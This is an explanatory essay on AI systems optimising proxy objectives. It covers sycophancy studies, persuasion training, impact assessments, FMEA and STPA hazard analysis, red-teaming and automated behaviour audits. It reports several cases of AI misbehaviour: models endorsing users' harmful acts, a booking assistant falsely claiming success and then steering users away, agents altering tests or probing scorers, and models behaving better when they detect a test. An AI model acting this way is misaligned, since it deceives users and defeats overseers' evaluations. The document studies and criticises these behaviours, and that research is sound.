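Participants in both experiments nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. In the live chats, they mentioned objectivity about as often whichever version they had used. A developer who trained on these ratings would have favoured the version that left people less willing to apologise. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist who did not work on the study, compared the incentive to social media's addictive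 feedback loops.

The live experiment compared a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified with one instructed to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, but included no neutral chatbot. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The study also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether they later apologised.

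*Science* published an expanded version in March 2026, with 2,405 participants in three experiments. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that neither a more neutral tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI made a difference. A warning label or a more neutral tone may therefore help little if the model still tells people they were right. None of the companies whose models were tested commented directly on the study, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

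### How common it is

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, endorsed what users had done. They reported that the models did so 49% more often than people on average. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer. For example, one person had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Reddit verdicts are only a rough standard of right and wrong, but a model that overturns half of them in the user's favour offers little independent judgement. When users described harmful, deceptive or irresponsible acts, the models endorsed 47% of them, excluding answers that took no clear position.

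Other tests give very different figures because they measure different things. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gave two open models a user's philosophical opinion and a choice of two answers. Gemma 2 27B chose the user's side 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84%, where chance would give 50%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, though some of those changes may have corrected mistakes. The same paper warns that results shift substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against human opinion.

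These figures can't be combined into a single rate, and none of them covers the newest assistants of late 2026. A team deciding whether to release a new version can partly avoid these problems by giving the old and new versions the same test, because it mainly needs to know whether the behaviour has got worse.

### Training to win an audience

A developer may also train a model to win over people other than its user, such as customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. The two small models were instructed to stay truthful.

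El and Zou tried two training methods. The figures below are for the one that trained a model both to imitate the winning messages and to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o judged which messages contained misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
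| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The largest increase, 188.6% in disinformation, was Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% on social media. On the same task, Llama became more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only slightly more often. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because it sometimes pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another.

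In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated audience. But this only tests whether people like the pitches. Training on real customers might not produce the same falsehoods, since customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller who makes things up, as El and Zou acknowledge.

The harms also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, sales misrepresentation and populist campaign language still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. The experiment is fairly good evidence that training for popularity can make a model less honest, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much less honest any particular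 product would become.

### Agents that pursue an evaluator's score

An *agent* is a model that writes answers and also takes actions with software tools, such as making a purchase or editing files. The person or program that scores its work often sees only the result, or the agent's own report of it, so an agent can get a good score for a task it hasn't done.

Williams and colleagues simulated this with an assistant whose booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. The researchers then used another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This filter was also a proxy, and it recognised lies better than discouraging remarks. The assistant stopped making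 the false claims but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Automatic scoring avoids the weaknesses of human raters, but an agent can still score well without achieving the goal. A coding agent scored on whether it passes a set of tests could get full marks by altering the tests, unless developers have prevented this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A more capable agent has more ways to influence whatever scores it, so an assessor has to examine the scoring system as well as the task.

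El and Zou expect that sellers' agents will increasingly write for buyers' shopping assistants, which would make a simulated customer similar to the real one. A shopping assistant that relied on the seller's description could not detect that the silicone was made up.

Some of these failures are easy to look for before release. A team can give an agent tasks that are bound to fail, keep a record of its actions that the agent can't edit, and compare that record with what the agent tells the user. In the booking example, a few failed reservations would have exposed the false claims. Discouraging remarks about the weather are harder to catch, because each is reasonable advice on its own. To find them, the team would have to compare how often the assistant discourages travel when its booking tool works and when it doesn't.

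## Impact assessment and hazard analysis

Fairly simple tests before release would probably have exposed the health score's bias, the effect of Facebook's comment weights and GPT-4o's flattery. But a team has to think of a harm before it can test for it, and two established procedures are meant to help with that. An *impact assessment* is a documented review, done before a system is used, of whom it may affect, how, and what its owner will do about it. *Hazard analysis*, which comes from safety engineering, traces how a system could reach a state that leads to loss.

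### The stages of an impact assessment

Suppose a hospital wants to use a score to choose patients for extra care. It would first write down the score's purpose and the alternatives, such as referrals by doctors. Next it would list the people affected, including patients who aren't chosen. For each group, staff would describe possible harms and judge how severe and likely each is. They would then choose mitigations, such as changing the design or letting patients appeal. Finally, someone with authority would approve, amend or reject the plan and set a date for review.

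The first stage is the best time to question the proxy objective, because assessors take it as given in every later stage. If the hospital writes "help the patients with the greatest health needs" next to "predict next year's costs", a reader can ask whether the second is a fair substitute for the first. Writing only "identify high-risk patients" would hide the difference. Staff can question the proxy again when they list the affected groups, by asking who might be very ill and still cost little.

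An early assessment isn't enough, because the team may not have chosen the proxy yet. At the car-loan business CarCorp, staff settled on a credit-score threshold only as they found out what data they could get, so an assessment from the project's first month would have described a different system. The hospital should repeat the assessment whenever somebody changes the label, the reward or the weights.

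Judging likelihood is probably the weakest stage of hazard analysis for a new kind of system. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. One research scientist said that people often can't tell whether a risk is 10% or 90% likely. Severity is easier to judge, because a team can at least ask how many people a harm would reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. When a team doesn't know how likely a severe harm is, planning a test seems better than guessing a probability.

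### Three assessments that the law requires

Canada has the most detailed public form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a senior official to complete and release the assessment before a federal system goes into production. The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, which means roughly any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans have used the process.

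Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation deploys certain high-risk systems. The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what specific harms those people face, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

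This duty does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force in July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi worries that a provision letting organisations refer to their existing data protection assessments could narrow the exercise to privacy. An assessment limited to privacy could miss other harms, such as a score that passes over the sickest patients.

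Feeds come under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that these assessments cover recommender systems, the programs that choose or order what users see.

| | Canada's assessment | EU fundamental rights assessment | EU systemic risk assessment |
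|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Federal departments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users of credit and insurance systems | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| When | At the start of design, again before production, then on a schedule and after changes | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on the risks |
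| What it covers | The project, system, algorithm, decision, impact and data, plus mitigation | Use, affected people, specific harms, human oversight and remedies | Illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and health, including the well-being of minors |
| Who sees it | The public | The market surveillance authority | The European Commission and the national regulator, then the public in an edited version |

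Agent Liability EU, an unsigned compliance guide, describes the fundamental rights assessment as a document for supervisors, because the organisation must notify the authority when it finishes. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act also required public bodies to enter a summary in an EU database. Even so, a patient or borrower could read a Canadian assessment much more easily than most European ones.

### How the forms treat the proxy

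None of the three focuses on the choice of proxy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, in 13 areas. The published descriptions of these areas mention important topics such as protected characteristics, reversibility, data quality and appeals, but not whether the quantity the system predicts is a good substitute for the programme's goal. The closest item is about the system's expected performance against targets, which assumes that somebody has already chosen the right targets.

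The scoring has further weaknesses. A project can score up to 169 points on the risk questions, and its percentage of that total determines which of four levels it falls into, with stricter requirements at higher levels. It can also earn up to 77 points for mitigation. If it earns at least 80% of these, its risk score is reduced by 15%; otherwise there is no reduction. A project with 90 risk points (53%) and 61 mitigation points is therefore in Level III, "high impact". With one more mitigation point, its risk score would fall to 76.5 (45%), which would put it in Level II, "moderate impact".

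Consultation accounts for only 10 of the mitigation points. A department could therefore score nothing on consultation, earn the other 67 points and still get the full reduction. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions a department that hasn't investigated a danger may score lower than one that has. The impact score is itself a proxy, and a department that wanted fewer obligations would have some reason to optimise it.

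The Secretariat has guarded against some of this. Departments must publish the results, provide evidence on request and complete the form again before production, when they should know what the system predicts. The Secretariat also recommends a multidisciplinary team and more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people. These measures make a bad proxy easier to notice, but they don't require anyone to look for one.

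The EU's AI Act addresses the choice of proxy more directly in its requirements for builders than in its fundamental rights assessment. Annex IV requires the company that builds a high-risk system to record what it designed the system to optimise for, and Article 10 requires it to consider its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Both requirements concern construct validity, although the Act doesn't use that term. But the builder answers them in technical documentation meant for regulators, while the hospital or bank that uses the system writes the fundamental rights assessment. As a result, the people who understand the proxy may never compare their answers with those of the people who know the patients or customers it affects.

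The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider how the design of their recommender systems affects each risk. This requirement comes closest to a duty to examine engagement ranking, but a platform can describe the design without saying whether engagement is a good measure of what users value.

A small addition to each form would help. The organisation would state its goal, the exact quantity the system will optimise, who could fare badly on the goal even when that quantity looks good, and what independent evidence it has that the quantity tracks the goal. The European Commission could include these items in its template for the fundamental rights assessment, which its 2025 Omnibus proposal listed among the guidelines in preparation.

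### Failure mode and effects analysis

Impact assessments usually start from people and their rights, whereas *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, including on nuclear plants and the space shuttle. Analysts list what each part or step should do, and then the ways it could fail, known as *failure modes*. In typical failure modes, a function stops completely, works only partly, does too much or does something nobody intended.

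For each failure mode, the analysts give three scores from 1 to 10: severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). They multiply these to get a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D.

The highest possible score is 1,000, and the team deals with the highest-scoring failures first. On the detection scale, a 10 has to mean that controls will almost certainly miss the failure. Rismani and colleagues printed the scale the other way round in their interview study, which would lower the priority of the failures that are hardest to notice, but their later work uses the correct scale.

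Whether FMEA can find a proxy failure depends on how the analysts describe the function. These entries for the health score use invented numbers:

| Function as the team writes it | Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict next year's costs | One month of claims is missing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Find the patients who most need extra care | Very ill patients with low past spending get low scores | 8 | 9 | 8 | 576 |

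If an analyst describes a program's function as predicting the cost of patients' care, the analysis will miss the failure in which a sick patient whose care costs little is ranked low, because the program predicted that cost correctly. More generally, an analyst who records the proxy as the function will find only malfunctions. The remedy is to describe each function in terms of the intended goal, which takes a few minutes but requires someone to know the goal.

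Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores makes the result look more precise than it is. A failure that could kill someone, scored 10, 2 and 5, gets 100, the same as a nuisance scored 4, 5 and 5. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. It would be safer to review every failure with a very high severity score, whatever its combined score.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

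System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits proxy objectives better because it doesn't assume that a component must fail before harm occurs. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it with John Thomas from her theory that accidents come from inadequate control of a whole system, which may include software, people and organisations. Slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, distinguish unreliable but safe systems from reliable but unsafe ones, and assign the second kind to STPA.

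The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed, which it detected using sensitive sensors in the legs. These sensors also produced a signal when the legs unfurled. The engineers expected this signal but left it out of the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Both the sensors and the software worked as specified. The signal was in effect a proxy for landing, and it was inaccurate when the legs unfurled.

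The method has four steps. First, analysts identify *losses*, meaning anything of value that a stakeholder would find unacceptable to lose, and *hazards*, system states that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Second, they draw the *control structure*, in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. A controller may be a program, a person or a committee. Each controller has a *process model*, its representation of the process it controls, and a rule for deciding what to do. Third, analysts find *unsafe control actions*, and fourth, they work out what could cause them.

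A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. For an aircraft's brakes these are questions of timing and distance, but in organisations they more often concern who knew what when somebody made a decision.

### Working through an engagement-ranked feed

Suppose a team plans to give comments a high weight in a social media feed, as Facebook did in 2018. It starts with losses, which need not have anything to do with the metric:

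- L1: users' well-being, including time they would rather have spent on something else
- L2: civil relations between people who disagree about politics
- L3: publishers' ability to reach people with work they consider good
- L4: the company's users and revenue

The hazards are states that the company can control, each linked to the losses it could cause:

- H1: the service repeatedly shows people hostile posts they do not want (L1, L2, L4)
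- H2: the service holds people's attention for longer than they would choose (L1)
- H3: the service gives creators more reach for provoking people than for informing them (L2, L3)

"The feed contains political posts" would not be a hazard, because a working feed normally contains them. "The comment predictor is inaccurate" would be a cause of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes this early because doing so narrows the search. The team reverses each hazard to get a constraint. H3 becomes the rule that the service must not give creators more reach for provoking people than for informing them. Nobody can enforce this rule until the team decides how to recognise provocation, but writing it down makes the need for that decision clear.

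The next step is to diagram the control structure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) stresses that teams of people choose and evaluate a recommender's objectives, so a diagram of the software alone would omit some of the most important controllers.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | The company's main metric and the approval of launches | Summary metrics and memos |
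| Product team | The weights in the ranking formula | A/B tests, surveys and complaints |
| Ranking program | The order of posts in each feed | Clicks, comments and viewing time |

Diagramming the feedback shows, before anyone has discussed anger, that the ranking program receives data on whether people comment but not on whether they were glad to see the post. Creators also adjust to the ranking, but according to the table, the product team finds out only if publishers complain. A diagram that treated creators as a fixed supply of posts would leave out this adjustment. Voters who don't use the service provide no feedback.

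The team then takes each control action in turn. For changing the weight on comments, it might write:

| Way the action becomes unsafe | Example | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| The team acts when it should not | It raises the weight for all comments, although angry posts attract the most | H1, H3 |
| The team fails to act | It leaves the weight alone after users say their feeds have got worse | H1 |
| The team acts too late | It lowers the weight after publishers have already changed what they make | H3 |
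| The team stops too soon | It lowers the weight for an election and restores it a week later | H1, H3 |

The last step is to look for causes. The product team may have a false process model, such as a belief that comments show meaningful contact between friends. It may lack feedback, perhaps because nobody surveys the heaviest users separately. Its decision rule may be wrong, or another part of the system may cancel the effect of a correct decision. For example, a team could lower the weight on comments while a component like Facebook's "downstream MSI" keeps promoting the same posts.

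It matters which of these causes is at work. At Facebook in 2020, the decision rule in Stepanov's memo, which protected the interaction metric, was a more serious obstacle than a lack of feedback, so more feedback would probably have changed little. An STPA of the software alone would have missed this rule. Including executives in the analysis would have put the rule in the diagram, and somebody would have had to defend it.

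Each cause leads to a requirement. Before raising a weight, the team must find out what users think of the posts the change would promote, using a measure not based on engagement, and ask a few publishers how they would respond. The company must also decide before launch how large a drop in the main metric it would accept to correct a harm.

The example is much easier to construct now that Facebook's history is known. In 2017 a team might have listed dozens of unsafe actions and given this one no special attention, since STPA doesn't estimate how likely each is. The analysis also depends on which losses the team defines in the first step. A company that counted only revenue and reputation as losses would have had no reason to list H2, unless it expected compulsive use to become a scandal.

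### Tests of both methods in machine learning

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons with older techniques, STPA found every cause that the others did and many more, at much lower cost. In some, the analysts did not know that the system had had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. Blind comparisons are the right kind of test, but the claim comes from the method's inventors, and the systems were not feeds or language models.

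The evidence from machine learning consists mostly of demonstrations. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such models. They then used each method to analyse how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with safety filters, and how a film-maker uses it. The lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses. In total, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA, coincidentally, produced 47 unsafe actions.

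Some of the problems were familiar, such as filters that miss sexual images. Others seemed to be new. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also delete recent English words, many of which start in marginalised communities, so the model would serve artists from those communities badly. Both methods found that problem. Only STPA found that the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late for it to use them. This reflects a difference between the methods, since such a delay is not a failure of any step in the data pipeline.

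*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) extends STPA to two medical systems still in development: an alarm for blood infections in premature babies and an automatic insulin pump that learns its doses. Even if the infection alarm were acceptably accurate, a baby could die because a doctor misread the warning or trusted it too much, and a test of the model alone would miss this. If the hospital required doctors to follow the alarm, the program would in effect control the doctors, even if it were labelled decision support. The paper also adds a category of causes that older guides rarely needed, in which retraining or an update changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would fit this category.

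Learning systems also complicate the method. Engineers can usually read the rule an aircraft controller follows, but in reinforcement learning, training produces the control policy and nobody writes it out. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the method's steps for reinforcement learning. An analyst can still inspect the reward, which contains the proxy.

These studies show that people can use both methods on machine learning and find plausible problems that a test of the model would miss. They don't show how many of the problems would occur, or how many real ones the analysts overlooked. Rismani and colleagues checked their image findings against existing literature, and acknowledge that predictions of failures that haven't happened are hard to validate. They did the analysis themselves, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. Different analysts might have produced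 very different lists, so it would be useful to compare what several teams find in the same system.

Practitioners liked the methods' structure but doubted that their companies would adopt them. Their views are first impressions, because in the 2022 interviews by Rismani and colleagues, each participant heard a five-minute introduction to each method and discussed it for about ten minutes. Many thought STPA would need more training and cooperation between teams than FMEA. One product manager said the methods were so far from engineering culture that a company might have to hire "an entirely new type of person". The researchers also warn that neither method can settle whether a system ought to exist. For example, either could slightly improve the safety of software that guesses people's gender without addressing the objection that software shouldn't guess it.

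### Tools that help people list harms

A full STPA takes days and some training, so most teams will not do one. Researchers have therefore built tools that use language models to suggest harms. The two best known are AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, and Farsight, which Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024.

AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", starts from a description of how somebody plans to use a system. It pairs each group of affected people with each of several kinds of problematic behaviour, such as a false alarm, and turns every pair into a short unfinished story. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the stories by describing harms. They described 4,113 harms across five scenarios. People and the model together gave a more varied set than either alone, and different behaviours led to different types of harm.

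The study also included interviews with nine professionals who work on responsible AI. They found affected groups and harms that they believed they would otherwise have missed, but some worried that AHA! replaces imagining harms with reviewing them. The worry is reasonable, because AHA! generated more than 800 harms per scenario on average, and reading them at one minute each would take nearly 14 hours.

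Farsight is a tool that developers use while writing the instructions for an application based on a language model. It shows news reports of related incidents and generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study of 42 people who build prototypes of such applications, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. They also paid more attention to end users and to harms beyond the immediate ones. This improvement is stronger evidence of the tool's value than participants' approval of a list of harms would be, because it suggests that they learned something they could apply without the tool.

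Neither evaluation shows that teams that listed more harms had better foresight. To test that, researchers would have to collect predictions before a release, then count how many serious harms the team had predicted, how many it had missed and how many false alarms it had to read through. False alarms matter because a list of 800 harms will probably include the important one, but is little help if nobody can pick it out.

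These tools may also be less useful for anticipating proxy failures than errors. Farsight takes its news reports from the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann expects to under-represent harms from systems that work as intended. Prompts about misbehaviour may also draw attention to wrong answers and away from a score that accurately measures the wrong thing. A developer can partly correct for this by adding a prompt to describe who would be worse off if the system achieved the highest possible score.

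### Do these documents become paperwork?

Critics of impact assessments say that people learn to write whatever gets a project approved. In the largest experiment in making researchers write about the consequences of their work, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact. It replaced the requirement with a checklist the following year.

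Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of the statements and found that they varied in how specific and certain they were and in how much they emphasized good or bad effects. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who compiled the statements from the whole conference, concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. These findings support part of the charge. Researchers whose papers depended on technical merit had little reason to spend days on a paragraph about society, and many worked on theory with no particular use in mind. The statements are therefore limited evidence about a hospital or a platform that knows exactly what it will release and to whom.

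Published assessments of real products are a better test, and the early signs are mixed at best. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit and publish a summary. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it applies to their software. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first risk assessments that platforms published under the Digital Services Act. The coalition complained that the assessments concentrated on what users post and paid too little attention to risks from the platforms' own design, including recommender systems. The groups campaign for stricter regulation, but anyone can check their complaint against the reports because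 the reports are public.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act may encourage some copying, because in similar cases it lets an organisation rely on an earlier impact assessment, including one by the company that built the system. This saves effort when two hospitals use the same tool in the same way, but if they serve different patients, the borrowed assessment may not describe the second hospital's patients or the records used to score them.

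Defenders of these documents reasonably reply that the final text is only part of the benefit. Carina Prunkl and colleagues (2021) expected the NeurIPS requirement to help researchers anticipate consequences and to strengthen norms of responsible research, effects that readers of the statements can't observe. Rismani and colleagues make a related point about STPA, that no procedure can force an analyst to be thorough, but writing down the losses lets other people notice and challenge omissions. Even a generic document creates a record that an auditor, a journalist or a court can later compare with what happened.

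This reply is convincing when someone with the power to act on the document will read it. It is much weaker when a team can opt out of review or writes the assessment after the launch date is fixed. The 2022 interviews suggest that both problems were common. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but participants described teams that could choose whether to take part and reviewers who could not make anyone act on their findings.

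A reader can identify at least the emptiest assessments by checking whether the text would still make sense with another system's name in it. "The model may be biased, and we will monitor outcomes" could describe almost any system. A more useful assessment would say, "The score predicts cost, so it may rank uninsured diabetics too low. Before launch, we will compare their blood sugar with that of other patients who have the same score." This describes a specific system and commits its owner to a test that the system could fail.

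## What red-teaming can and cannot find

Red-teaming tests a system by having people or programs try to make it misbehave. It can show that the system actually causes a harm, which an impact assessment or a hazard analysis can only predict. The practice comes from the military and computer security, and companies began to apply it widely to language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### How an exercise runs

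*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, describes four steps that most red-teaming exercises on generative AI share. The organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, asks them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyses the results so that developers can correct the system and test later systems. The report draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events.

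Suppose a health service plans to release a chatbot that tells patients whether they need a doctor. The organiser of the red-team exercise first sets the scope, including which version the team will test and which safeguards will be on. The organiser then describes the threat, including who might be harmed, how, and what result would count as a failure. "A patient with chest pain plays it down, and the chatbot tells them to wait" is specific enough to test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's red team, recommends starting from possible harms and working backwards, rather than from a list of attacks.

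Testers then probe the chatbot and repeat the conversations that look worrying, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Someone has to judge whether each answer is a failure. Microsoft's team found that a language model can do this for simple questions, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but is less reliable in fields like medicine, where the team turned to experts.

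*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the final report say what the testers tried and which serious risks they knowingly left out. Someone then has to repair the faults. At Microsoft the product team does this, and the red team may test again because a repair can introduce new problems.

### Experts, crowds and programs

Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, on systems that included GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found three kinds of team: experts in subjects such as law or health care, crowd workers or people attending an event, and language models. In two of the six exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release, whereas crowd members typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some people with limited time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Language models can hold far more conversations than people can,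 but they mostly test for what their instructions or training data describe.

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2023. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a Data & Society brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, reports that more than 2,200 people tested eight language models in 50-minute sessions. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or claim to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of all submissions. Participants were trying to make the models fail, so this figure does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. And because the challenges were fixed in advance, participants could not discover kinds of harm that the organisers had not thought of.

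### Why red teams miss proxy harms

Red teams usually look for bad answers to hostile prompts, but proxy objectives seldom cause harm that way. In April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users who were not attacking it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

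Some harms also build up slowly, so a tester with a 50-minute slot would see only the beginning. One warm reply to a lonely person may be kind, but hundreds of them may encourage that person to stop seeing friends.

Other harms cannot be seen in any single output. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that described, for example, a secretary talking to a boss, without giving either person's gender. Because one picture of a female secretary is not a fault in itself, the team sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand to look for a pattern. The bias in the American health score could not be seen in any one patient's score either.

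Red-teaming can miss rare failures even when each one is obvious. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. A team that holds 1,000 typical conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A service where 500 million people each have one conversation a week would have 50,000 failures a week. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on situations where failure is more likely, but then they need some idea of who is vulnerable.

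People may disagree about whether a proxy harm is a harm. Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming works when everyone can agree that the team has found a flaw, and doesn't work when the outcome is complex or contested. A leaked credit card number is clearly a flaw, but it is much harder to say when reassurance becomes flattery. Other harms raise the same difficulty. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with risks that people agree about, such as leaks of private information.

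### Automated behaviour audits

Automated audits make it practical to test many ordinary situations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and a language model called the *auditor* plays the user in a conversation with the model under test. In one scenario, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. A second model, the *judge*, scores the transcript on 36 measures by default, and the tool picks out the most concerning transcripts for people to read.

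In a pilot of its own auditing tool, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 scores for each model under test. Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did particularly well on a measure of whether models encourage users' delusions, which Anthropic calls an extreme form of sycophancy. This good result for the company's own model is less worrying because the judges came from three companies, although Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

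A developer can't use the scores to estimate how often real users will meet a behaviour, because they are averages over many scenarios that aren't designed to elicit it. The scores are more useful for comparing an old version with a new one. A run is small enough to repeat for each candidate. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, used 106 of the tool's scenarios three times each, or about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns per model.

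Auditors also make mistakes. Early versions asked leading questions, invented obviously artificial situations, and either gave up after one refusal or badgered the model into behaviour that matters only if it arises naturally. Anthropic improved the auditor's instructions but still describes the results as imperfect. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would with a real user.

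Judge models can fail too. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two models to rate the auditor's behaviour, and one of them declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly ones about weapons and cyberattacks. If refusals cluster in one subject, an average over the remaining transcripts may be misleading.

Testing an audit on models with known faults helps show how much it misses. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Anthropic's later tool, Bloom, examines a single behaviour at a time, such as delusional sycophancy. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, a second-hand summary, reports that Anthropic instructed models to show ten different quirks, and that Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones in nine cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to. This is encouraging, but a deliberate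 quirk is probably easier to detect than a habit a model picked up from users' ratings. Anthropic also checked the judges against human labels on 40 transcripts, which is too few to measure error rates well for rare behaviours.

### Long conversations with vulnerable users

To find harms that build up over a conversation, testers can have a language model play a vulnerable user for many turns. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three medical triage chatbots over WhatsApp, with up to ten turns per conversation. In one typical exchange, the chatbot correctly told the simulated patient to seek emergency care. The patient then played down the symptom without adding any medical information, and the chatbot withdrew its advice, a failure that a single-turn test would have missed.

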